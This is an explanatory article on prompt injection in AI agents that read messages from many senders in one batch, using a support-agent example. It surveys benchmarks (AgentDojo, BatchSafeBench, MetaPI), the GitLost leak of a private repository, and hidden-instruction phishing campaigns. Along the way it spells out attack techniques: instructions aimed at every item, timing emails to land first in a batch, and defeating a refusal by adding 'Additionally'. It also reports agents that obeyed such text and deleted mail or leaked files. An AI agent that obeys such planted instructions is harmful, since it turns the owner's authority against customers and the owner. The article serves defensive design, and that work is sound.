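# Mixing trusted and untrusted messages in agents that read events in batches

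## Why agents read messages from many senders together

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies and individuals use agents to answer email, sort bug reports, look into alerts and write code. Many agents run unattended. They start on a schedule or when something happens, collect whatever has arrived since the last run, and read it all together. The senders range from the owner of the business to anyone who has found its email address, and a language model cannot reliably give each message only the weight its sender deserves.

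By itself, a model only turns text into more text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that makes a model into an agent. Software assembles a context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The context starts with the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's job and the tools it may use, and the user's request if there is one. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function (such as sending an email) and its inputs. The software runs the function, appends the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final answer. Anything a tool returns, such as the body of a stranger's email, therefore ends up in the same context as the developer's instructions.

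### How events reach an agent

An agent that monitors an inbox or a server gets its work from an event stream, whereas a chat assistant waits for its user to type. An event stream is a running record of things that have happened, such as an email arriving, someone commenting on a bug report, or an error rate crossing a limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply-chain agent that subscribes to inventory events and, when stock runs low, places the reorder and files the purchase order without anyone starting a conversation.

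Events reach the agent through polling or webhooks. In polling, the agent's software checks a service for new events at intervals. With a webhook, as soon as an event occurs, the service sends a web request to an address the developer has registered. *About webhooks*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, favours webhooks for monitoring many things at once because they take less effort and fewer resources than polling and deliver news almost immediately. It considers polling suitable for occasional or small needs.

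The choice of trigger also affects which messages share a context. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers several triggers for its coding agent's scheduled tasks. One of its examples is a nightly task that reads every issue opened since the last run, labels the issues, assigns them to people and posts a summary to the team's chat. The agent then reads bug reports from strangers and colleagues in the same context. A GitHub trigger in the same product starts a fresh session for every event, so two updates to one proposed code change produce two independent sessions. OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat services. Its *Heartbeat migration* describes a setup that creates a "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes by default in the agent's main conversation, alongside the text already there, instead of in a fresh session.

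An agent that receives events by webhook may still read several at once, because new events queue up while it is running. When the run ends, the software has to hand over either the next event or the whole backlog. One setting in OpenClaw's *Command queue* merges compatible waiting messages into a single turn.

### A support agent with 20 items

A software company might have a support agent that runs every ten minutes. On one run, the agent finds 20 items, each a message or an event, and its software places them all in one context. Items that share a context and a run form a batch.

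| Items | Number | Who can put text into them |
|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | 14 | Anyone who knows the support address |
| Public issue comments | 3 | Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site |
| Monitoring alerts | 2 | The company's monitoring software, which may copy in outside text such as a failed request |
| Message from the owner | 1 | The owner |

The owner's message reads "refund order 1182 if the customer has asked". The agent can reply to a sender, attach a label, issue a refund and write to memory, a store of notes that it reads on later runs. These are all consequential actions, meaning they have effects outside the model. One of the 14 emails is a hostile item, which an attacker wrote to influence the agent and sent to the same public address that the real customers use.

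Only the owner's message can authorize a refund, but it does not contain enough information to act on. To find out whether the customer has asked for one, the agent must read the emails, which anyone can write. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents against injections that fit their context, treats this as a common situation, in which people leave open which bill to pay or which message to send and the agent decides from what it reads during the task. A rule that the agent must ignore email when it decides on refunds would be safe, but the agent could not then carry out the owner's instruction.

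### The reasons for batching

Given the risk, a cautious developer might prefer 20 separate runs with one item each. The usual objection is cost, because the support agent's system prompt (refund policy, product notes, tool descriptions) is the same for every item, and the model would read it 20 times instead of once. *Batch Prompting* (2023), which proposed the technique for sets of independent questions, gives the saving as a drop from N calls to N/b, where b is the number of questions in each call. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026) found that accuracy barely changed in small batches and dropped steeply in large ones, most of all for the smallest model tested, so even a developer concerned only with cost should limit the batch size. Both papers studied questions that a model answers in a single call. An agent calls the model again after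 each round of tool calls, so a run with 20 items will seldom take only one call.

Another reason is that people correct themselves. A customer writes at 10:02 to cancel a subscription and at 10:06 to say that only the trial should end. An agent that handles the earlier email alone cancels the wrong thing. Makers of chat agents allow for such corrections. OpenClaw's *Messages* describes a setting that joins rapid messages from the same sender into one turn, and Replit, whose agent builds applications, lets a user add a correction to a turn that is already running. This justifies keeping one person's messages together, but not adding a stranger's to them.

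Finally, some tasks cannot be done one item at a time. The agent has to compare the emails to rank them by urgency. It needs some view of all seven items to spot that five customers are complaining about the outage behind the two monitoring alerts, and some view of everything to write a daily summary. Comparison, unlike cost or correction, requires combining material from different senders at some point.

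### Prompt injection

Putting trusted and untrusted messages together in an agent's context can expose it to prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it act against the wishes of the people it works for. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the CV for interview.

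The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for instance, a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the same fix can't be applied to language models. A model receives the developer's instructions and the attacker's email as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training the model to prefer instructions from the system prompt, or putting markers around outside text, makes a sentence in an email less likely to steer the next tool call, but nothing in the model rules it out.

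David C prefers to think of a model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. The support agent can issue refunds and the hostile correspondent cannot, so the attacker only needs to get the agent to issue one. Since the model will always be somewhat vulnerable to such tricks, the practical advice is to use ordinary software to limit what a confused agent can do.

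Removing every instruction from outside text would also remove requests the owner wants the agent to notice. Customer emails consist largely of instructions, such as "Please refund my order." *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, makes the same point about tool results in general, which may properly include an instruction to enter a code that has just arrived in the inbox.

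*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) takes the objection further and argues that the contrast between instructions and data is too narrow. Its evidence includes a test of two filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 businesslike emails. Some of the emails asserted authority, for example by citing an agreement that someone had supposedly approved earlier, and matching neutral versions did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. An email that mentions an earlier approval may well be honest, and its wording doesn't settle whether it is. If the difference between honest and hostile emails lies in facts outside the text, no filter that reads only the text will find it. This supports the paper's argument, even if it also makes the test unfair to the filters.

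In computer security, the integrity of data is the degree to which one can trust that no attacker has shaped it, and confidentiality concerns who may see it. A hostile email that obtains a refund has damaged the integrity of the information the agent used to decide, and one that gets another customer's address into a reply has breached confidentiality. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. Under that rule, a support agent that has read the emails as raw text could not then decide freely about refunds.

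### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

Claims about agent safety usually rest on two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes correctly when nobody is attacking. Both are needed because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero.

Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a purpose-built benchmark that simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and file storage; a Slack team chat; a bank; and a travel agency. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill that is stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each task is paired with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629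 test cases. In each case, the benchmark plants the attack somewhere the agent will read while doing the task, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks, for example, whether the money moved and whether the bill was paid. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as judge because an injection that fools the agent may also fool the judge. They also report utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The benchmark has since grown, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) counts 949 pairs of task and attack.

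Recent AgentDojo scores need to be read with some care, because current models largely resist its standard attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried the best known of these attacks on two 2026 models, in 20 banking cases each, and it never succeeded, even without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks instead of reusing old ones, shows that new attacks may succeed where the standard one fails. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the standard attack succeeded in under 10% of cases. A filter named PIGuard reduced this to zero but also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Generated attacks then got through the filter in 8.2% of cases, more often than the standard attack had succeeded with no filter.

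Tests outside AgentDojo's simulated settings support the same conclusion. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts set up for the purpose. Across five models from early 2026, between 10.7% and 29.6% of attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text affected the run and the attacker's goal was met, so the figure excludes the agent's ordinary mistakes. *Bounded Agents* cites a lower range, 0.5% to 8.5%, from 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who sends one email per run to an agent that wakes every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, can expect about five successes a week.

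### What the agent ought to do with each item

AgentDojo records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. It does not measure whether the agent handled each of the other messages in the inbox as it would have without the attack. That is the natural standard for an agent that reads in batches, because its handling of each item should depend only on that item and on trusted instructions, except where the task calls for comparison.

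In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, Yue and Yao (2025) state that when a service puts questions from several users into one prompt, each question should influence only its own answer. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) call this requirement separability and define it exactly. Let *c* be an item's surroundings in the prompt, meaning which other items are there, their order, and the item's position among them. Let *Y*ᵢ(*c*) be the model's verdict on item *i* in those surroundings. The model is separable when *Y*ᵢ(*c*) = *Y*ᵢ(*c*′) for every item *i* and every pair of surroundings *c* and *c*′.

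Models fall short of this even with no attacker present. When Xie and Alanwar split the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25, between 11% and 22% of decisions changed on two tasks with many borderline cases, judging harm in social-media comments and grading short answers. On the easier task of rating reviews, 2.9% to 3.9% changed. These were small models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Larger ones, with up to 32 billion, still changed 6% to 15% of decisions on the two harder tasks.

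The support agent needs a slightly looser standard than a grader does, because the owner's request links two items. Suppose the customer behind order 1182 has sent one email. The refund decision may then depend on the owner's message and that email, but deleting any of the other 18 items, including the hostile one, should not change it. A daily summary may draw on all 20 items, but the hostile email should affect its own line and not the lines about other customers. Cross-item interference occurs when one item changes how the agent handles another and the task gives no reason for it to.

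## How one hostile message changes the handling of the others

The hostile email in the support agent's batch can affect the other 19 items only by influencing the model. The attacker's text stays in the agent's context while it handles another customer's email, an alert or the owner's message, and may change what the model writes next. What the attacker gains depends on which of these items is affected.

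### Kinds of harm

The most direct attack is an instruction that applies to every message in the batch. The attacker asks an ordinary question about an invoice and adds that all replies today must end with a link to the new account page, which is actually a phishing site. If the agent complies, 13 customers receive the link from the company's address, in replies to questions they asked.

An attacker can also use the batch to read other people's mail. The agent has 13 other customers' emails in its context when it replies to the attacker, so a request to quote "the previous ticket" could put another customer's address into that reply. Some leaks don't need a reply. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes a flaw in an email assistant that could be triggered when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. One untrusted email could make the assistant submit the contents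 of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. The assistant was allowed to load images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. A form stores the data contained in a requested web address, so the assistant submitted the emails' text when it tried to load a fake image from that address. The company has since fixed the flaw.

For someone breaking into the company's servers, the two monitoring alerts matter most. An email saying that maintenance is planned and that any alerts during it are tests may lead the agent to label a real alarm as low priority. The attacker doesn't need to know what the alert will look like, because the email gives the agent a false rule for interpreting all of them. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang et al., 2026) records an attack of this type on an assistant whose user wanted it to delete all read email threads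 except starred and priority ones. The attack text, in the preview of an unrelated notification email, looked like a technical note about the export format. It said that the usual field no longer showed priority for some threads. The agent accepted this and deleted two priority threads along with the eleven it was right to delete.

Rankings are vulnerable because one item can rise only if others fall. If the owner asks which customers to call first, an email written to look like the most serious case pushes the rest down. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect with ten résumés from equally qualified applicants for an IT support job. One résumé contained an extra sentence that either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate first. On DeepSeek-V3.2, either sentence raised the résumé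 by about four places on average, which is almost to the top from the average place of 5.5. On GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the praise raised it by 0.6 places and the instruction by 2.4.

Differences in quality did not always protect the stronger applicants. In another test, five of the applicants had ten years of experience and five had five years. The instruction raised a less experienced applicant by an average of 6.5 places on DeepSeek-V3.2. Only four rivals had equally little experience, so that applicant must often have overtaken more experienced people. The gains shrank as more applicants used the trick and came close to zero once about 80% of them did, so the harm from several hostile items can't be estimated by adding up the harm from each. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the same weakness in document search, whether the model compares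 two documents, orders a list or picks the best from a set. Attackers can distort totals in a similar way. If the owner asks how many customers are complaining about the outage, an attacker can send one email claiming to speak for 40 of them, or send 40 emails.

Finally, the attacker can try to use the owner's authority. The crudest way is to forge the owner's name or make part of an email look like a separate message. A subtler way is to fill in a detail that the owner left open. For order 1182, the agent already plans to issue a refund, so the attacker only has to change where the money goes. Wang and colleagues found that, on personal-assistant tasks, redirecting an action the agent already planned worked more often than adding a new one.

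They separate such attacks from honest influence by asking what each sender is entitled to decide. A company that sends a bill may set the amount on it. A job candidate may describe their own skills but cannot order the recruiter to hire them. In one of their test cases, a merchant was entitled to write its own product names and used one to say that the customer's delivery address had changed. The agent sent the order to the attacker's address, even after the simulated customer questioned it. By the same standard, the customer behind order 1182 may ask for a refund on that order but cannot decide what happens to order 1190.

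### BatchSafeBench

Yue and Yao built a benchmark, BatchSafeBench, to measure how often an instruction addressed to every item succeeds. They took 200 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and 200 reading questions from HotpotQA, and grouped each set into 40 batches of five. The maths batches included worked examples, and the reading batches included the documents needed to answer the questions. They used GPT-4o to generate attack instructions and kept 150. Fifty are content attacks, which add something to the answer, such as a phishing link, without changing the answer itself. The other 100, half for maths and half for reading, are reasoning attacks, which interfere with the working or the answer, for instance by telling the model to square every number. They tested each batch with 50 content attacks and 50 reasoning attacks, adding one instruction at a time to a random question,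 which gave 8,000 test cases across the 80 batches.

GPT-4o was also the judge. It compared the answers with and without the attack and counted how many of the five had changed as the attacker wanted. Its judgements matched those of human reviewers on 98.5% of answers. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent, first with no defence and then under three variations.

| Model | Batches of 5 | Batches of 10 | Told to treat questions independently | Same instruction, adapted attack |
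|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 91.9 | 46.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2 | 92.3 | 52.8 | 84.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 69.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8 | 75.3 | 55.4 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0 | 59.4 | 49.1 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8 | 58.7 | 57.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 cases) | 96.8 | 94.6 | 85.7 | 91.5 |

Reasoning attacks cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the maths problems from 92.0% to 24.6%. Content attacks left it at 90.3%, so most users would have received a correct answer with the attacker's text attached. That may be more dangerous for a support agent, because a correct answer gives the customer a reason to trust a link the attacker adds beneath it.

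Doubling the batch size made little difference, but the attack's position in the batch mattered. The attack worked best in the first question, and it tended to work better in the last than in the middle. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between the first and middle positions reached 27 percentage points. If an agent lists items in order of arrival, an attacker can aim for first place in the next batch by sending an email just after a run has started.

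The models were far more sensitive to offensive wording than to interference itself, so a polite request to add a link contained nothing to trigger a refusal. When Yue and Yao replaced the content attacks with instructions to append hate speech, the success rate fell to 30.9% on GPT-4o and 10.1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although DeepSeek-R1 still complied in 95.1% of cases.

The undefended rates are hard to apply directly to an agent for two reasons. First, the judge counted all five answers, including the answer to the attacker's own question. Even if that answer changed every time, GPT-4o must have altered at least 91% of the other users' answers on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least 62%. Second, and more seriously, the undefended prompt consisted mainly of formatting guidance, apart from the examples or documents and the questions, so a model had little reason to think that the questions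 came from different people. If one person writes five questions and wants every answer to end with the same phrase, a helpful model should comply.

Yue and Yao tested a defence in which an instruction before the batch told the model to treat each question as a separate request from a different user and to ignore anything in one question about the others. The attack's success rate fell to 0.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only halved on GPT-4o. They then adapted the attack by adding a claim that all the questions came from the attacker and that the earlier instruction no longer applied. This largely worked on GPT-4o, but succeeded in only 1.7% of cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One sentence in the system prompt is therefore worth having, but how much it protects depends on the model, and developers would have to retest it whenever they change models.

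#### Detecting an attacked batch

Another defence is to detect an attacked batch before the model answers it. A model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, which it revises at each layer. Yue and Yao trained a probe on the last layer's list for the final token. The probe is a linear classifier that adds up the numbers using learned weights and labels the batch "attacked" or "clean". They trained it on batches with an attack instruction and the same batches without one. A service could then process the questions from any flagged batch one at a time.

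On Qwen2.5 7B, the probe was right in 94.3% of cases when its training included the attack instructions used in the test, and in 92.1% when it was trained on only 20 others. For Llama 3.2 3B on unfamiliar instructions, the four figures for individual attack types are identical to Qwen's for familiar instructions, but the averages differ. This looks like a copying error, so the Qwen result is safer to use.

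The probe's accuracy of 92.1% is less impressive when attacks are rare. If 20 batches in 1,000 contain an attack, and the probe is wrong equally often on attacked and clean batches, it would catch about 18 of the 20 and raise about 77 false alarms. That is tolerable if an alarm only leads to separate processing, which costs money but harms nobody. More seriously, the result may not carry over to email. The clean batches consisted of maths and reading questions, in which a sentence that begins "you are required to" stands out, whereas customers write such sentences all the time. The probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents a closed model does not have.

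#### How the instruction reaches other answers

Yue and Yao also looked inside Llama 3.2 3B for the parts that carry the interference. Models of this type contain hundreds of attention heads, small components that pass information from selected earlier tokens to the token the model is working on. The experiment used pairs of prompts that differ by one word. The attack prompt asks for a phrase at the end of "every answer", and the harmless prompt asks for it at the end of "this answer". The first question is an honest one, and both prompts stop just after its answer. The model then adds the attacker's phrase if it was given the attack prompt, or begins the second answer if it was given the harmless one.

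They ran the twin and saved the output of every head. Then they ran the attack prompt many times, each time replacing the output of one head with the saved one, a method called activation patching. Let *a* be the first token of the attacker's phrase and *b* the first token of the second answer. With *P* for the model's probabilities before the replacement and *P*′ for those after it, the score of a head is

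½ [ (*P*′(*b*) − *P*(*b*)) / *P*(*b*) + (*P*(*a*) − *P*′(*a*)) / *P*′(*a*) ].

An attention head scores high if replacing it makes the honest continuation more likely and the attacker's phrase less likely. A few heads stood out across 100 batches, including head 3 in layer 12, and they attended almost entirely to the attack instruction. This explains how a sentence in one question can affect the answer to another. Switching those heads off is not yet a defence, because the model may also need them for useful tasks, such as applying the developer's instructions to every item. The experiment covered five attack instructions on one small model.

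### Newer measurements

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, so the rates in BatchSafeBench are weak evidence of how often the same attacks would work today. Later studies still find that messages in a batch affect one another. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, found that GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash often answer a harmful request in a batch of harmless questions, although they refuse the same request on its own. Harmless messages can therefore also change how a model handles a hostile one.

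*MetaPI* comes closer to the support agent's situation because its agents use tools and its attackers include "bystanders", people whose text the agent comes across while doing something else. Wang and colleagues generated 183 attacks across three kinds of simulated task. Against an undefended agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 50.0% of attacks succeeded in personal-assistant tasks, 45.9% in customer-service tasks and 44.4% in command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted more attacks in the personal-assistant tasks, but more than 20% still succeeded. An attacking model had up to 12 rounds to improve each text, so these figures apply to attackers who can practise repeatedly on a copy of the agent.

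*MetaPI*'s most useful result for batching is that, on the assistant tasks, attacks hidden in text irrelevant to the user's request succeeded about as often, on average, as attacks in text the agent needed. A developer therefore can't assume that the agent will ignore an irrelevant email. However, *MetaPI* measures whether the attacker's goal was met and does not check for smaller changes in how the agent handled each honest item.

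An agent can also protect itself by checking a message against other sources. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes attempts to slip false values to an agent through an email mixed in with 14 to 20 legitimate ones. The agent compared the values with five other sources on the machine. All five agreed with each other and contradicted the email, so the agent flagged it as probable fraud. Planting a file that agreed with the email did not help, because more sources still contradicted it. The agent also rejected all email from unknown addresses, regardless of content. A support agent cannot do that, because most of its customers are strangers, and it lacks a similar set of sources for checking many of their claims.

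### The chance of sharing a context with an attacker

How many honest items an attacker can reach depends on the size of the batch. Let *q* be the share of incoming items that are hostile and *n* the number of items in a batch, so that each item has *n* − 1 neighbours. If every neighbour is honest with probability 1 − *q*, independently of the others, then all of them are honest with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. An honest item therefore shares its context with at least one hostile item with probability

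1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Items in a batch | If 0.1% of items are hostile | If 1% of items are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 17.4% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 38.9% |

The support agent handles 2,880 items a day, in 144 runs of 20. If 0.1% are hostile, it receives about three hostile items a day, and about 54 legitimate items share a context with one of them. Giving each item its own context would prevent this sharing, but the agent would still have to read the three hostile items.

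An honest item that shares a context with a hostile message is not always mishandled. Multiplying the 54 such items a day by the attack success rate gives a rough estimate of how many would be. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates in BatchSafeBench, the agent would mishandle about 38 honest items a day without the instruction to treat items independently, and one every two or three days with it. Halving the batch size would only halve either figure. A careful prompt on a resistant model can therefore prevent more errors than smaller batches, but only isolation removes the risk to other items in the batch however good the attack is.

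The formula also assumes that hostile items arrive at random, but attackers have no reason to send them that way. If an attacker sends one email in every ten-minute interval, hostile items make up 5% of the total. The formula then predicts that 62% of honest items will share a batch with a hostile one, when in fact all of them will. An attacker with a particular target needs only one email. If the company announces outages on a public status page, an email sent as an outage begins has a good chance of landing in the same batch as the alerts. If an agent reads the day's bug reports once a night, timing doesn't matter, because a report posted at any hour will share a context with all the others.

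When hostile items arrive in a flood, they land in a few batches and leave the rest without any. Fewer honest items then share a batch with a hostile one than if the same daily average were spread out, but those that do may share it with a dozen. A flood can also push honest items out of a batch of limited size, or include messages that falsely confirm one another, which is support that the single email in *ClawSafety* lacked.

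The volume of bulk mail can change abruptly. Microsoft's email security service flagged about 21,000 messages containing a rare kind of invisible character on 8 February 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day (Microsoft, 2026). Most came from a group of about 150 finance-themed domains. The sending continued for about three months, almost entirely on weekdays, so a monthly average for *q* would have been wrong on nearly every day. The messages that Microsoft examined contained no instructions for AI systems. The senders had put the invisible characters inside words such as "funding" to stop filters from recognising those words. Other checks, such as the sender's reputation, still caught more than 99% of the messages, so a developer whose agent sits behind a filter should estimate *q* from the mail that gets through.

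### Hidden instructions in real email

Attackers put text for AI systems into real email during 2026, mostly to fool the systems that screen it. Scholten and Filar (2026) write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, has seen try to make a security tool pass a harmful email as safe. They analyse a campaign that used a fake shared document to steal passwords. After a long blank space below the document, the email contained text that imitated browser data and an AI system's own notes, including a first-person statement that it ignores embedded instructions. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes a simpler trick, in which the attacker hides text copied from a legitimate newsletter. This text could change the verdict if the other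 warning signs are weak. In both cases the attacker wants a better verdict on one email and is not trying to affect how the system handles others.

By October, some attackers were writing emails to manipulate assistants that summarize mail or act on it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, describes examples from the security company Barracuda. In one, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority action to its summary, telling the reader to change a vendor's payment details. In a summary of a whole inbox, that action would appear next to requests from genuine senders. Barracuda also analysed a phishing campaign that combined a password-protected attachment with a hidden injection, but did not say how widespread it was.

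Another campaign, which Sublime Security observed on 22 October, tried to make agents forward mail (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). Financial controllers received false invoices for about $88,000, apparently from their own executives. Invisible characters in the email spelled out an instruction to forward it, with its PDF, to what looked like the company's accounts-payable address. If an agent had obeyed, the invoice would have arrived from the controller's mailbox, which colleagues may trust. When Sublime Security tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any agent forwarding the invoice or any company paying it.

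The clearest evidence that hidden text can work on a recent model is a laboratory test in Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, which used a summarizer built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all ten runs, the summary gave the attacker's invoice amount, more than five times the real one, and never mentioned that the email contained a second version of the facts. Gibney deliberately left out every protection. The model was also set to vary its output as little as possible, so ten successes are little more evidence than one. The summarizer read one email at a time, so the test doesn't show whether the hidden text would have changed the summary of any other email.

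## Sorting and grouping messages before the model reads them

A hostile email affects other items mainly through the context they share, so the developer has to decide which items to group. That decision depends on who can write each item and what the agent can do after reading it.

### Listing sources and actions

The developer starts by listing every source of text, including text the agent fetches during a run. For agents that work on code, *GitInject* (2026) names the descriptions of proposed code changes, bug reports from anonymous users, comments in third-party code and web pages the agent opens during research. The developer then records the widest group of people who can add text to each source. That group can include strangers even when an internal system delivers the text. For example, an order record comes from the company's own database, but customers may be able to type a delivery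 note into it.

The developer should next list every consequential action the agent's credentials allow, not just those its prompt asks for. The agents in *GitInject* hold an access token for the code, can post public comments and run commands, and in some set-ups can start further automated jobs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without showing which actions anyone has authorized. The developer therefore has to ask, for each source and each action, whether that source should be able to cause it. For the support agent, the answers might look like this.

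| Source | Reply | Label | Refund | Write to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | To that customer | That email | Only as evidence about the customer's own order | No |
| Issue comment | To that commenter | That comment | No | No |
| Monitoring alert | No | That alert | No | No |
| Owner's message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When all 20 items share a context, the model reads all four sources before it chooses any action, so every source can influence every action. Of the 16 pairs of source and action, six are forbidden in the table and another six are restricted. For each of those 12, the developer needs to group the items differently, remove a tool from the run, or add a check in ordinary software. Listing the private data the agent can read also helps, because a permitted action such as a reply can leak it.

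### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quicker check, a rule of thumb against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally all at once. With all three, a stranger can write text that tells the agent what data to look for and where to send it. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. But the rule covers only data theft, so it can miss other attacks, such as an email that gets the agent to issue a refund.

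Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session begins with a fresh context. If an agent needs all three properties in the same session, Meta requires supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

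The support agent has all three properties on every run, since it reads strangers' emails (A), can access customers' details and the refund system (B), and can send replies and money (C). Meta describes three remedies for a similar email assistant. Reading only trusted senders' mail removes A, but a support desk has to read mail from strangers. Working in a test environment without real data removes B, but then the agent can't refund anyone. Having a person approve each outgoing message restricts C. This is the only practical remedy, but if every run resembled the example, someone would have to check about 2,000 email replies a day. Meta concedes that the rule fits background processes badly, and that people may confirm a warning without reading it.

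The rule applies to each session, so the developer can also split the work between two runs. One run could read the emails and attach labels, while a second run that can issue refunds reads only the owner's message and the order records. The split fails if the first run passes a free-text summary to the second, since the summary may repeat the attacker's words. Meta also allows a one-way switch inside a session. For example, an agent could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

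An agent can follow the Rule of Two and still do harm. Suppose an agent reads untrusted emails from 14 customers (A) and replies to them (C), but has no access to private data or sensitive systems (B), unless the company's email account counts as one. A hostile email could still make it send all the other customers a phishing link. An agent that only ranks emails for the owner has A and B, and one email could still push a real emergency to the bottom of the list. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says that it does not rule out misinformation in an agent's answer.

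### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed an attack it called GitLost on an agent with all three properties. The agent ran on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which lets developers describe an automated task in plain English and has a coding agent carry it out when something happens in a repository (the store of a project's code and files). GitHub had launched the product in February and, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), made it generally available on 28 October.

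Levi, in *GitLost*, gives Noma's own account. The workflow started whenever an issue was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and body and could answer with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting, and among other things it asked for the contents of a README file, a project's introductory notes, in a private repository.
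2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent.
3. The agent fetched the README files from the public repository and the private one.
4. It posted both in a comment that anyone could read.

An attacker would need only the ability to open an issue, with no password or programming skill. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories for the demonstration, so this is evidence that the attack works, not that anyone has been attacked this way.

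The model refused the original instruction but complied when Noma put "Additionally" in front of it. Noma attributes this to the model treating the instruction as a continuation of its existing task. Whatever the reason, a refusal that one added word can bypass shouldn't be the only thing protecting private files from instructions in a public issue.

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights puts more of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions, and notes that GitHub's guidance recommends giving agents as few as possible. An inventory would have exposed the problem either way, because anyone could write an issue, the agent could read private files, and its answer was public. Without access to the private repository, the agent could not have leaked the file, however the attacker worded the request. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub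 AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the cause as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions lie and where its inputs come from.

According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, GitHub did not respond to questions from the news site The Register and had not added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. In February 2026, GitHub's *Security Best Practices* stated that, by default, only people with at least write access could start a workflow. This would not necessarily have helped, because the person who starts the agent may not have written what it reads. In Noma's test, an automation assigned the issue.

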